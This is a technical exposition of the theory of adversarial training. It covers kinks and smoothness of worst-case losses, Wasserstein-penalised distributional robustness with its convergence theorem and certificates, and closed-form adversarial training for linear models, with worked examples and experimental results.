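At kinks, the bound holds for any choice of subgradient. The last term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound allows the gradient to jump. With ε = 0.3 and L_θz = 1, it allows a jump of 0.6, six times a tolerance of τ = 0.1, after an arbitrarily small step. For ReLU networks the bound has further constants, because the loss gradient can jump even when the input is fixed.

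Liu and colleagues illustrate the jump with the loss log(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. The adversary moves x up if θ is positive and down if θ is negative, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). Its slope is (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right, a jump of ε. This equals the leftover term if L_θz is evaluated at θ = 0, where it is 1/2.

For ε = 0.6 the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so descent can pass through the kink and continue towards negative θ. For ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the kink is the minimum. The adversary can then change the sign of the input, and the model does best by ignoring the input. Liu and colleagues prove the same for linear classifiers with three or more classes, where setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss once ε is large enough.

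The leftover term weakens the guarantee for training. Liu and colleagues analyse SGD with a constant step size and show that, for long runs and any γ of at least 2, the probability that the gradient exceeds γεL_θz is at most 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4). This bound is trivial at γ = 2, where it equals 1, but falls to one third at γ = 4 and about 5% at γ = 10. Large gradients therefore become unlikely, but the threshold for a large gradient is proportional to ε and does not fall with more training. Xiao, Fan and colleagues call a function with this kind of leftover term approximately smooth, and observe that the property gives no better convergence rate than the one for general non-smooth functions. They use it instead to study why adversarially trained networks overfit.

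Later work still relies on the same kind of bound. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) describes the gradient as "affine Lipschitz" and cites a guarantee that training with a small step size approaches a neighbourhood of a local minimum, whose size includes a term of order ε². This may be enough when ε is small, but it is weaker than the guarantee for a smooth objective, where more steps can reach any tolerance.

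Liu and colleagues also looked for jumps in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the parameters a small distance in opposite directions and compared the adversarial perturbations found at the two points. The perturbations were very similar when the parameters moved along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction in which the loss curved most. This is fairly direct evidence that the attack can change a great deal over a short distance, though the perturbations were found by PGD and may not be the true maximisers.

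Their curvature measurements are less informative about how the attack moves. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, grew with ε. But according to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026), the standard practice, including in the 2020 experiments, is to hold the adversarial examples fixed while computing the Hessian. That measures the curvature corresponding to L_θθ and leaves out L_θz·L_zθ/λ, the term that can grow without limit. Feng and Paudice do the same because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. They find that this curvature first rises during adversarial training and then oscillates with a downward trend, ending well below the level it hovers around in ordinary training with the same step size. Curvature measured this way can be low even if the worst-case loss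 has many kinks.

### The shape of the allowed set

In *Relationship Between Nonsmoothness in Adversarial Training, Constraints of Attacks, and Flatness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier analysis ignores how the attack depends on the parameters. The bound is still correct, since the worst input can jump by 2ε, but it allows for such a jump everywhere, including at parameters where the worst input barely moves. The objection is stronger against Liu and colleagues' separate treatment of binary logistic regression, where they fix the norm of the weights at 1 before differentiating. This removes the term through which the attack depends on the weights.

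For a linear classifier with logistic loss, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩ + ε‖w‖*)), where ‖w‖* is the dual norm. Any kink in this loss must come from ‖w‖*.

With a Euclidean ball, the worst perturbation is −yεw/‖w‖. It turns continuously as w changes, except at w = 0, where it has no direction. Kanai and colleagues accordingly find that the worst-case loss is smooth away from zero. Differentiating twice shows how quickly smoothness deteriorates near zero, because the curvature is at most

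(‖x‖ + ε)²/4 + ε/‖w‖.

With ‖x‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 0.4 when ‖w‖ = 1 and about 10.3 when ‖w‖ = 0.01. A training run that keeps the weights away from zero therefore has a finite smoothness constant. Sabelli's analysis of SGD requires a non-zero starting point for the same reason.

With an ℓ∞ ball, the worst perturbation is −yε·sign(w). It stays constant while the weights keep their signs, so the ε/‖w‖ term disappears. When a weight changes sign, the corresponding coordinate of the perturbation jumps by 2ε and the gradient jumps by 2εp, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label at the worst input. The objective therefore has kinks on every plane where some weight is zero, and a classifier of 784-pixel digits has 784 such planes.

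Training can easily end up on those planes. Suppose a feature equals 0.1 in every positive example and −0.1 in every negative one, and ε is 0.3. If its weight is positive, the adversary can change the feature in a positive example from a helpful 0.1 to a harmful −0.2, so gradient descent lowers the weight. If the weight is negative, the adversary increases the feature to 0.4, so gradient descent raises the weight. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weight toward zero from both sides, and with a fixed step size the weight keeps overshooting zero.

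Feng and Paudice prove that this can do harm in full-batch gradient descent for logistic regression, with an ℓ∞ adversary and data that a linear classifier can separate even after perturbation. For any perturbation radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still above its lowest possible value by an amount that depends only on the radius. On such data the loss also rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step, and large steps can speed up convergence. The adversarial loss does converge on any single robustly separable dataset, at a rate of about 1/t after t steps, but no single rate holds for all datasets.

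Smoothness depends on the loss function as well as the ball. For linear regression with squared loss, Xiao, Qin and colleagues locate the kinks at θ = 0 for a Euclidean ball, at sign changes for an ℓ∞ ball, and at weights of equal absolute value for an ℓ₁ ball. They leave out the points where the model fits an example exactly. At such a point the adversary can do equal damage by pushing the prediction up or down. With x = y = 1 and a single parameter, the worst-case loss is (|θ − 1| + ε|θ|)², and its slope jumps by 4ε at the perfect fit, θ = 1. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its loss always rises as the prediction moves towards the wrong label. So a Euclidean ball does not give smoothness away from zero for every linear model.

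### Attacks inside the set and on its boundary

For general losses, Kanai and colleagues distinguish attacks inside the allowed set from those on its boundary. The constraint does not affect small movements of an attack inside the set. If the loss is also strongly concave near the worst input, the constant L_θθ + L_θz·L_zθ/λ applies locally, with λ measured at that input.

On the boundary of a Euclidean ball, the ball's own curvature can do the work of strong concavity. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. At a maximum on the boundary it points straight outward. Moving a small distance s sideways along the sphere also brings the input inward by about s²/(2ε), which lowers the loss by about ‖g‖s²/(2ε). The ball therefore contributes a curvature of ‖g‖/ε. If the loss curves upward by at most c in the sideways directions, the quantity

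‖g‖/ε − c

replaces λ, provided it is positive. For the linear classifier c is zero, and this calculation reproduces the ε/‖w‖ term. More generally, a small Euclidean ball gives a locally smooth worst-case loss wherever the input gradient is not too small, even if the loss is convex in the input.

This local argument doesn't rule out a second maximum far away on the sphere. If that maximum overtakes the first as the parameters change, the worst input jumps from one to the other and the worst-case loss has a kink. Neural networks probably have such kinks even with Euclidean balls, since separate PGD runs on the same image tend to end far apart with nearly equal losses.

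An ℓ∞ ball has flat faces and sharp corners. If the worst input is at a corner and every coordinate of g is non-zero there, small parameter changes don't move it. When a coordinate of g passes through zero, the worst input slides along the edge if the loss is concave enough in that coordinate, but jumps to the next corner if the loss is convex in it. Kanai and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ constraints can cause more non-smoothness than Euclidean ones.

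They also find that flattening the loss in the input tends to make the worst-case loss less smooth in the parameters. This is awkward because a robust model's loss should change little when the input does. The formula for the Euclidean ball shows how this can happen. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, an input gradient of length 0.5 gives a λ of 4. Reducing that length to 0.11 gives a λ of 0.1, which makes the extra term in the smoothness constant 40 times as large if nothing else changes. When the loss is nearly flat, perturbations in different directions raise it by similar amounts, so a small change in the parameters can greatly change the direction of the worst one.

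In practice other things change too, and the outcome depends on how the loss becomes flat. In the linear classifier, the extra curvature is εp/‖w‖, where p is again the probability of the wrong label at the worst input. Shrinking the weights flattens the loss but increases this term. Classifying the example more confidently flattens the loss by reducing p, which also reduces the term. Kanai and colleagues' remedy is EntropySGD, an optimiser that smooths the loss over nearby parameters rather than over nearby inputs.

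## Penalising the perturbation instead of bounding it

Strong concavity in the input would stop the worst input from jumping, but ordinary losses rarely have it. Sinha and colleagues obtain it by changing the adversary's problem. Their adversary may move an input any distance but pays for the movement. For a training input x, they replace the worst-case loss with the surrogate

φ_γ(θ; x) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − (γ/2)‖z − x‖² }

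Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the label stays fixed, and γ sets how heavily moving the input is penalised. A large γ means a weak adversary. If γ is large enough, the inner maximisation becomes strongly concave and the surrogate becomes smooth in the parameters.

The same surrogate appears when one trains a model to do well on every probability distribution close to the training data. This connection gives the penalty an interpretation and leads to a robustness guarantee.

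### The cost of moving a distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the expected loss under the worst probability distribution near the observed one. Sinha and colleagues measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance. Picture the training set as n heaps of earth, each with mass 1/n. The adversary may carry earth to new places, and carrying one unit of mass from x to z costs c(z, x). The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is the total cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

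W(P, Q) = min E[c(Z, X)]

The minimum is over all ways of pairing a random draw Z from P with a random draw X from Q. With c(z, x) = ½‖z − x‖², multiplying the cost by γ gives the penalty above. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary never does it. An infinite cost can also keep part of an input fixed, such as every pixel outside a small patch.

The budget ρ limits half the squared distance an input moves, averaged over all examples. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.005, the adversary could move every input by 0.1, or move one input by 1 and leave the other 99 alone. An adversary that moves each input by at most ε keeps this average at or below ε²/2, so an adversary with the budget ρ = ε²/2 can copy any of its attacks. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017) therefore describes the distributional adversary as the stronger of the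 two.

The difference can be large, because the distributional adversary can also split the mass at a training example and move only part of it. Suppose the loss is 0 up to distance 1.5 from the only training example and rises to 1 at distance 2. An adversary with radius 1 cannot raise the loss. The corresponding budget, ρ = 0.5, lets the distributional adversary move a quarter of the mass to distance 2, which raises the expected loss to 0.25.

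### From distributions back to single examples

Searching over all nearby distributions looks much harder than searching over perturbations. A duality theorem reduces it to a separate search for each example and a choice of one number. If the loss and the cost are continuous, then for any ρ > 0

max { E_P[ℓ] : W(P, Q) ≤ ρ } = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_Q[φ_γ] }

One half of the theorem takes only a few lines. Suppose P satisfies W(P, Q) ≤ ρ. For any γ, the expected loss under P is at most

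γρ + E_P[ℓ] − γW(P, Q)

because the budget is at least as large as the amount spent. Under the cheapest transport plan, E_P[ℓ] − γW(P, Q) is the average of ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, x) over all the mass moved from x to z. No destination z can make that quantity larger than φ_γ(θ; x). The expected loss under P is therefore at most γρ plus the average surrogate, whatever γ is.

The other half is that the best γ closes the gap. This holds even if the loss is not concave in the input, because the adversary chooses a distribution. The expected loss is linear in that distribution, the Wasserstein cost is convex in it, and leaving the data alone uses none of the budget. Under these conditions, a constraint and its best penalty give the same value. The conditions would fail for an adversary who had to move each input as a whole, as in the example with the split heap.

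For a fixed γ, the average surrogate is exactly the highest expected loss an adversary can achieve after subtracting a penalty of γ per unit of Wasserstein cost. Sinha and colleagues fix γ and minimise this average instead of choosing ρ in advance, because the best γ for a given ρ may be too small to make the search easy.

### How large the penalty must be

Let L_zz be the constant that bounds how fast the input gradient ∇zℓ changes as the input moves, with the parameters fixed. A loss with this property lies below a parabola at every point:

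ℓ(θ; z′) ≤ ℓ(θ; z) + ⟨∇zℓ(θ; z), z′ − z⟩ + (L_zz/2)‖z′ − z‖²

The penalty contributes a curvature of exactly −γ in every direction. Subtracting it changes the last coefficient from L_zz/2 to (L_zz − γ)/2, so for γ > L_zz the adversary's objective is strongly concave with constant γ − L_zz. The lemma on smooth worst-case losses then applies with λ = γ − L_zz. The penalty does not involve θ, so the other constants are those of the original loss, and the surrogate is smooth with constant

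L_φ = L_θθ + L_θz·L_zθ/(γ − L_zz)

A non-negative loss cannot be very concave around a well-fitted example, but the penalised objective can, because it can take negative values far from the example.

The search is also simple. Gradient ascent with step size 1/γ repeats

z ← x + ∇zℓ(θ; z)/γ

starting from z = x. Each step multiplies the distance to the maximiser by at most L_zz/γ. If γ is twice L_zz, fifteen steps shrink that distance by a factor of more than 30,000. If γ is only 1.1 times L_zz, the guarantee is that they shrink it to 24% of its original value.

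### Squared loss, worked by hand

Suppose a model predicts θx and has squared loss ½(θx − y)². Write r for the residual θx − y. Moving the input by δ changes the residual to r + θδ, so the adversary maximises

½(r + θδ)² − (γ/2)δ²

The coefficient of δ² is (θ² − γ)/2. If γ exceeds θ², this is a parabola with its peak at δ* = θr/(γ − θ²), and its height there is

φ_γ = γr²/(2(γ − θ²))

If γ is less than θ², the objective grows without limit, so the surrogate is infinite. At γ = θ² the squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, so the surrogate is infinite unless r = 0.

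With θ = r = 1, the ordinary loss is 0.5 and L_zz = θ² = 1.

| | γ = 4 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst movement δ* | 1/3 | 10 |
| Loss at the worst input | 0.89 | 60.5 |
| Penalty | 0.22 | 55 |
| Surrogate φ_γ | 0.67 | 5.5 |

Both values of γ satisfy the condition, but the search is much slower for γ = 1.1. With γ = 4, the first three ascent steps give δ = 0.25, 0.313 and 0.328, already close to the maximiser at 1/3. With γ = 1.1, δ is only 7.6 after fifteen steps, while the maximiser is 10. The objective there is 5.2, about 5% below its maximum, but the effect on training is larger. If x = 1 and y = 0, the gradient with respect to θ is 74 at the input the search returned, compared with 121 at the true worst input.

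The example also shows that L_zz can depend on the parameters. With γ = 4, the surrogate is finite only for θ between −2 and 2, and a large training step could move θ outside that range. The convergence theorem of Sinha and colleagues assumes that a single L_zz holds for all parameter values. Even linear regression violates this assumption unless θ is bounded.

### The training algorithm and its error floor

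Each training step draws an example, runs gradient ascent on the penalised objective, and takes a gradient descent step on the loss at the perturbed input. The procedure differs from PGD training only in the gradient ascent, which subtracts the gradient of the penalty and doesn't project onto a ball.

The convergence theorem allows for an imperfect search. Let ξ be the largest amount by which the search falls short of the maximum. Let Δ be the initial gap and σ² the gradient variance, both now for the surrogate. With a suitable constant step size and T ≥ L_φΔ/σ², the average of the expected squared gradient norm over T steps is at most

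4σ√(L_φΔ/T) + 4L_θz²ξ/(γ − L_zz)

The first term shrinks as training continues, at the same rate as in ordinary training. The second is an error floor that further training does not remove. It arises because the returned input can differ from the true maximiser. Strong concavity limits the distance between them to at most √(2ξ/(γ − L_zz)), and the parameter gradient changes by at most L_θz times that distance. Sinha and colleagues originally published a floor half as high because they left out the factor of 2 under the square root, and they corrected it in a 2020 revision.

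To bring the average squared gradient below τ², one can give each term half of the allowance. This requires

T ≥ 64σ²L_φΔ/τ⁴ and ξ ≤ τ²(γ − L_zz)/(8L_θz²)

Halving the tolerance therefore requires 16 times as many training steps and a search four times as accurate. Because ascent converges geometrically, the extra accuracy adds only a fixed number of inner steps each time the tolerance halves. That number grows as γ approaches L_zz, and so does L_φ. If all four smoothness constants are 1, L_φ is 2 at γ = 2 and 11 at γ = 1.1. The bound is infinite at γ = L_zz, although the text introducing the theorem allows that value.

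So the theorem supports the claim that adversarial training converges at the ordinary rate, provided γ stays well above L_zz. The theorem also requires a loss that is smooth in the input. This rules out ReLU networks, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommend replacing ReLUs with smoother units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 otherwise.

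### A certificate for any budget

The easy half of the duality theorem holds for every γ, so the surrogate used in training gives an upper bound on the loss for any budget. For a radius ε, the worst-case loss on a set of examples is on average at most

γε²/2 + (average of φ_γ)

The first term doesn't depend on the parameters, so minimising the surrogate minimises this bound for every radius, though the bound is tighter at some radii than at others. In the worked example with γ = 4, the bound is exact at ε = 1/3, where the constrained and penalised adversaries choose the same attack.

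| Radius ε | True worst-case loss, ½(1 + ε)² | Certificate with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

With many examples, the bound is exact for the distributional adversary when its budget is ρ̂, the average transport cost of moving each example to its penalised worst input. The bound can still be loose for an adversary with a fixed radius, because that adversary cannot move one example further by moving another less.

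Sinha and colleagues extend the certificate from the training set to the population it was drawn from. For bounded losses, the population bound adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n, and it holds with high probability for all parameters, budgets and penalties at once. They also prove that ρ̂ generalises from the training set to new data. But the added term depends on how rich the class of models is, and they concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. Their practical alternative is to compute the certificate directly on test examples, which needs no statistical term but covers only those examples.

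All of these certificates require the true value of φ_γ or an upper bound on it. A search that stops early returns a smaller value, which can make the certificate wrong. If the penalised objective is strongly concave, adding ‖v‖²/(2(γ − L_zz)) corrects this, where v is the objective's gradient at the point where the search stopped. Without strong concavity, the search may have missed a much higher maximum elsewhere, and no such correction is available.

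### Which radius does a penalty correspond to?

People who train robust models usually want protection at a particular radius. On a Euclidean ball, a worst input z* on the boundary has a gradient g that points straight outward, so g = m(z* − x) with

m = ‖g‖/ε

The gradient of the penalty at z* cancels g exactly when γ = m. The constrained attack is therefore a stationary point of the penalised problem with this γ.

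If m is greater than L_zz, the penalised objective is strongly concave and z* is its only maximiser. It is also the only maximiser of the loss on the ball. Any other input in the ball is no farther from x than z* is, so its penalty is no larger. If its loss were at least as high as the loss at z*, its penalised value would be too, and z* would not be the only maximiser of the penalised objective.

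To be sure of this before finding the attack, let G be the smallest input-gradient norm anywhere on the ball. If

ε < G/L_zz

then the maximum lies on the boundary and m exceeds L_zz there. The same argument applies to every boundary point where ascent could stop, so the search has no false peak to get stuck on. This rules out the distant second maximum that a purely local analysis of the sphere cannot exclude. Since the gradient norm falls by at most L_zzε within the ball, it is enough to check that ε is less than half the gradient norm at the clean input divided by L_zz.

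In the worked example, m = 1 + 1/ε, so m is 4 at ε = 1/3 and 1.1 at ε = 10. The clean gradient is 1, so the check guarantees an easy search for ε below 0.5. At ε = 10, a constrained search that starts at δ = −2 moves to δ = −10, where the loss is 40.5, and misses the true maximum of 60.5 at δ = 10. A penalised search with γ = 1.1 approaches δ = 10 from any starting point. The penalty can therefore remove a false peak, but only if the right γ is known in advance.

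A single γ also gives different examples different radii. The penalised attack moves an input by ‖g‖/γ, with g evaluated at the attacked input. If γ = 1 and the model is a logistic classifier whose weight vector has length 1, this distance equals the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label after the attack, which might be 0.5 for one example and 0.01 for another. Penalised training therefore moves examples furthest when the model classifies them wrongly or with little confidence, whereas constrained training usually moves every example by ε. The formula for m also suggests raising γ in proportion to 1/ε as the radius shrinks. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang, 2018) recommends the same scaling over a fixed large multiplier.

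### Do trained models meet the condition?

The largest ε the condition allows depends heavily on how one measures L_zz. Suppose the same logistic classifier labels an example correctly and gives the wrong label probability 0.01. The example is 4.6 from the decision boundary, and the input gradient there has length 0.01. The curvature of the logistic loss can reach 1/4, but only near the decision boundary, far from this example. Setting L_zz = 1/4 guarantees an easy search only up to ε of about 0.04, while using the largest curvature within the ball raises the limit to about 0.43. The search is easy beyond either limit for a linear model, because its worst input has a formula, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

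Global bounds on curvature are far looser for neural networks. Sinha and colleagues derived such a bound by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices and the smoothness constants of the layers. In the 2020 revision, they tested what happens when γ exceeds this bound by training small networks on MNIST with several values of γ and attacking them with ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Training | Bound on L_zz | Error without attack | Error at ε = 0.05 | Error at ε = 0.10 |
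|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| γ = 1 | 1,230,000 | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| γ = 100 | 1,810,000 | 1.5% | 91.6% | 100% |
| γ = 10,000 | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| γ = 10,000,000 | 1,970,000 | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |

Only the last network has a γ above its bound, and it is no more robust than the ordinary one because the adversary hardly changes the images. With a γ that large, even an input gradient of length 100 would move an image by less than 0.00001. The useful network has γ = 1, which is more than a million times too small to satisfy the bound.

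They then tried to lower the bound by penalising large weights. The heaviest penalty reduced it to about 800, but the error without any attack rose to nearly 12%. At γ = 1,000, the error at ε = 0.05 was 43.6%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary training with the same weight penalty. The weight penalty had made the networks more robust, and the adversary again gave no further improvement. They could not find a setting that combined good accuracy, noticeable robustness from the adversary, and a γ above the bound.

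This is the strongest evidence against applying the theorem to practical networks. The inner problem may still be easy at γ = 1, because the bound could exceed the true curvature by orders of magnitude. But anyone who wants both the guarantee and a useful amount of robustness needs a much better way to measure curvature.

One alternative is to compute the matrix of second derivatives at each training point, which Sinha and colleagues describe as an approximate check. In their main MNIST experiment, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. That is encouraging, but checking individual points doesn't establish the curvature between them, and the theorem requires strong concavity everywhere.

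### Experiments with small and large perturbations

The experiments use the cost ‖z − x‖² without the factor of one half, so the condition for strong concavity becomes 2γ > L_zz. To train the rival methods with Euclidean attacks, Sinha and colleagues set the attack radius to √ρ̂, the root-mean-square distance that the penalised adversary moved the training examples. For ℓ∞ attacks, they set it to the average ℓ∞ length of the same adversary's perturbations.

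A synthetic task came closest to meeting the theory's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2. They removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes, and 70% of the remaining points lay inside. The networks had two hidden layers, of four and two units. With γ = 2 and ELU units, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data.

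Because most points lie inside the circle, a robust classifier should push its boundary outward into the gap. Penalised training did this more than ordinary or one-step adversarial training. The boundary was also symmetric with ELUs, like the data, but lopsided with ReLUs. The certificate was almost exact near the budget reached in training.

The main MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network with ELUs, 15 inner steps during training, and γ equal to 0.04 times the average length of an image, or about 0.37. Every method, including ordinary training, classified more than 99% of clean test images correctly. Under PGD attacks with small Euclidean or ℓ∞ perturbations, all the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one, and penalised training did best.

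They call this experiment "unprincipled" in the revision because they did not choose γ to guarantee concavity. The certificate they plotted for MNIST has the same weakness, since the search may have underestimated the surrogate for the 2% of training points without strong concavity. The plotted curve stayed above the measured test loss, but they measured that loss with the same kind of search.

The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and the methods' results became harder to distinguish. Compared with networks trained with ℓ∞ attacks at the larger budget, penalised training still did better on clean images and small perturbations but worse on large ones, especially ℓ∞ attacks. They state that for large budgets their method is a heuristic like the others.

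The ℓ∞ norm is also a problem for the theory, because a squared ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest coordinate of the perturbation and adds no curvature when a smaller coordinate changes. Sinha and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this penalty, but without a convergence guarantee. The Euclidean certificate can cover an ℓ∞ ball only if its radius is very large. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains perturbations of Euclidean length up to 8.4, while the average image has length 9.2.

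*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) raises a related objection. It praises the principled approach but calls the threat model weaker than that of Mądry and colleagues, and limited to imperceptibly small perturbations that are never well defined. The objection is that the guarantees cover only very small budgets. This is compatible with the result that a distributional adversary is the stronger one, because that result compares adversaries with equal budgets.

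The revision added a larger image task, sorting photographs of dogs into 120 breeds with a ResNet-50 network. The curvature bound for the whole network was useless, so for the experiment with guarantees, Sinha and colleagues froze most of the network and let the adversary perturb its internal features instead of the pixels. The bound for the remaining layers was 822.5, and they chose γ above it. The search converged within twenty inner steps. A guarantee about features extends to pixels only if one can also bound how much a pixel change can alter the features. When they trained the whole network against pixel perturbations, the results were competitive with other methods but had no guarantees.

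Penalised training also worked on a control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, the adversary perturbed the state that followed each action. The ordinary and robust controllers both lasted about 400 steps in the original environment. With a pole of twice the mass, the ordinary controller averaged 150 steps and the robust one 334. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 190 and 399. The controllers used a table of discretised states rather than a neural network, so these results support the idea of training on perturbed transitions more than they support the theory for networks.

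### Running time, reception and later work

The abstract's claim that the method needs little computation refers to the number of training steps, not the running time. Training was 5 to 10 times slower, about the same slowdown as for other adversarial training methods. This is to be expected, because the penalty changes what the inner search is guaranteed to find but not the amount of computation in each step.

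A larger γ would reduce the number of inner steps needed, bringing the running time closer to that of ordinary training. But the penalised attack moves an input by at most its clean gradient norm divided by γ − L_zz, so a larger γ also reduces robustness and eventually makes the adversary too weak to matter.

Sinha and colleagues presented the work as a talk at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes its reviews. According to Packt Hub's *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Applying Principled Adversarial Training*, a second-hand summary of those reviews, the scores totalled 27 out of 30. One reviewer accepted the central claim that robust training is as difficult as the original problem, for smooth losses and when one does not ask for too much robustness. The summary also lists complaints that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that the paper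 lacked proper baselines. The MNIST results in the 2020 revision support the reviewer's condition about the amount of robustness.

Later work has kept the distributional adversary, but its inner problem takes more computation to solve. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) fine-tunes image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and uses a 20-step attack for every batch. It limits the added computation by starting from networks that others had trained to be robust, in some cases for 100 to 200 epochs, and fine-tuning them for at most 20. Because the attack maximises a different loss from the one that training minimises, the gradient at the perturbed input is not the gradient of a single surrogate, and the convergence theorem for penalised training does not apply.

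## Linear and kernel models, where the maximum can be computed exactly

A linear model depends on its input x only through the score ⟨w, x⟩, where w is the vector of weights. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by ⟨w, δ⟩. By the definition of the dual norm, this change can take any value from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖* when δ ranges over a ball of radius ε. The adversary therefore only has to choose one number from this interval, even when x has hundreds of pixels.

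For a classifier with labels y = ±1, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the classification is correct. If the loss h falls as the margin rises, the adversary does best by making the margin as small as possible, so the worst-case loss is

h(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖*).

In linear regression with squared loss, let r = ⟨w, x⟩ − y be the residual. The adversary pushes it further from zero in whichever direction it already points, and the worst-case loss is

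(|r| + ε‖w‖*)².

If w = (3, −4), ε = 0.1 and the margin is 1, a Euclidean adversary reduces the margin to 0.5 and an ℓ∞ adversary reduces it to 0.3. An ℓ₁ adversary, who may change the coordinates by 0.1 in total, reduces it to 0.6.

The worst perturbation has a formula too. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, give it for every ℓ_p norm. Its coordinate j is

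−εy·sign(w_j)·(|w_j|/‖w‖_q)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1 and every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by ε, which is the FGSM attack. One attack step therefore reaches the exact maximum, and further PGD steps cannot increase the loss. For other convex losses, *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the maximum can be found by comparing the loss at the two ends of the interval. The maximum is harder to compute for classifiers with three or more classes, because the usual loss depends on several scores at once.

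With these formulas, the inner maximisation adds very little computation. With n examples and d features, an ordinary gradient takes about nd operations. Computing ‖w‖* takes about d operations for the Euclidean and ℓ∞ adversaries, and the result can be reused for every example. The remaining difficulty is that the objective has kinks where ‖w‖* does and, in regression, also where the model fits an example exactly.

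### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

Averaging the worst-case squared loss over the examples and expanding the square gives

mean(r²) + 2ε‖w‖*·mean|r| + ε²‖w‖*².

The first term is ordinary least squares, and the other two penalise large weights, as statisticians have long done to prevent overfitting. Ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂², which shrinks all the weights. The lasso adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁, which also sets many of them exactly to zero. A Euclidean adversary leads to a penalty like that of ridge regression, and an ℓ∞ adversary, whose dual norm is ℓ₁, leads to one like the lasso's. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights as the amount of shrinkage varied.

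The likeness is not exact, because the middle term multiplies the norm by the average residual. Noisier data produce larger residuals and so a heavier penalty. A good penalty for the lasso depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown, but a good radius does not. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all the weights are zero at the minimum exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ|yᵢ|,

where the norm on the right is the adversary's own. Doubling all the outputs leaves this threshold unchanged. One can therefore simulate outputs of pure noise and choose the radius that would set the weights to zero 95% of the time.

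Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, tested this default on seven regression datasets. The adversarially trained model's R², the share of variance explained, was within 0.05 of that of a lasso tuned by cross-validation. When they attacked the test inputs with radius 0.2, it did better than the lasso on all seven. On a dataset of abalone ages, its R² under attack was 0.18, while the lasso's was −0.37.

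When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and adversarial training selects the one with the smallest dual norm for every radius up to a positive threshold. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a fit only as their penalties shrink to zero. For a single example with x = (3, 4) and y = 1 and a Euclidean adversary, the solution fits the example perfectly when ε is below 5 and is zero when ε is above 5. The fit stays perfect at a positive radius because |r|, the absolute residual, has a kink at r = 0. This kink causes difficulty for gradient methods, since the gradient jumps exactly at the solution.

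The adaptive penalty also changes the course of training. Sabelli studies SGD with a Euclidean adversary, Gaussian data and very many features. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a step size and ridge penalty that change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. With noise-free labels, a suitable constant step size moves ordinary least squares steadily towards its solution, but no constant step size guarantees this for the adversarial version, partly because the gradients of single examples are generally nonzero at the robust solution.

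### Moving the kink into a constraint

For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues remove the kink from the objective by introducing one extra variable t. They minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ρt) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖*,

where ρ > 0 is a scaling factor that the user chooses. A larger t can only increase the loss, so at the best solution ρt is as small as the constraint allows, namely ε‖w‖*. This gives back the worst-case loss. But the new objective applies the smooth function h to expressions that are linear in w and t, so it has no kinks, and it is convex if h is convex. The kink of the norm is now on the boundary of the allowed set, which is a convex cone.

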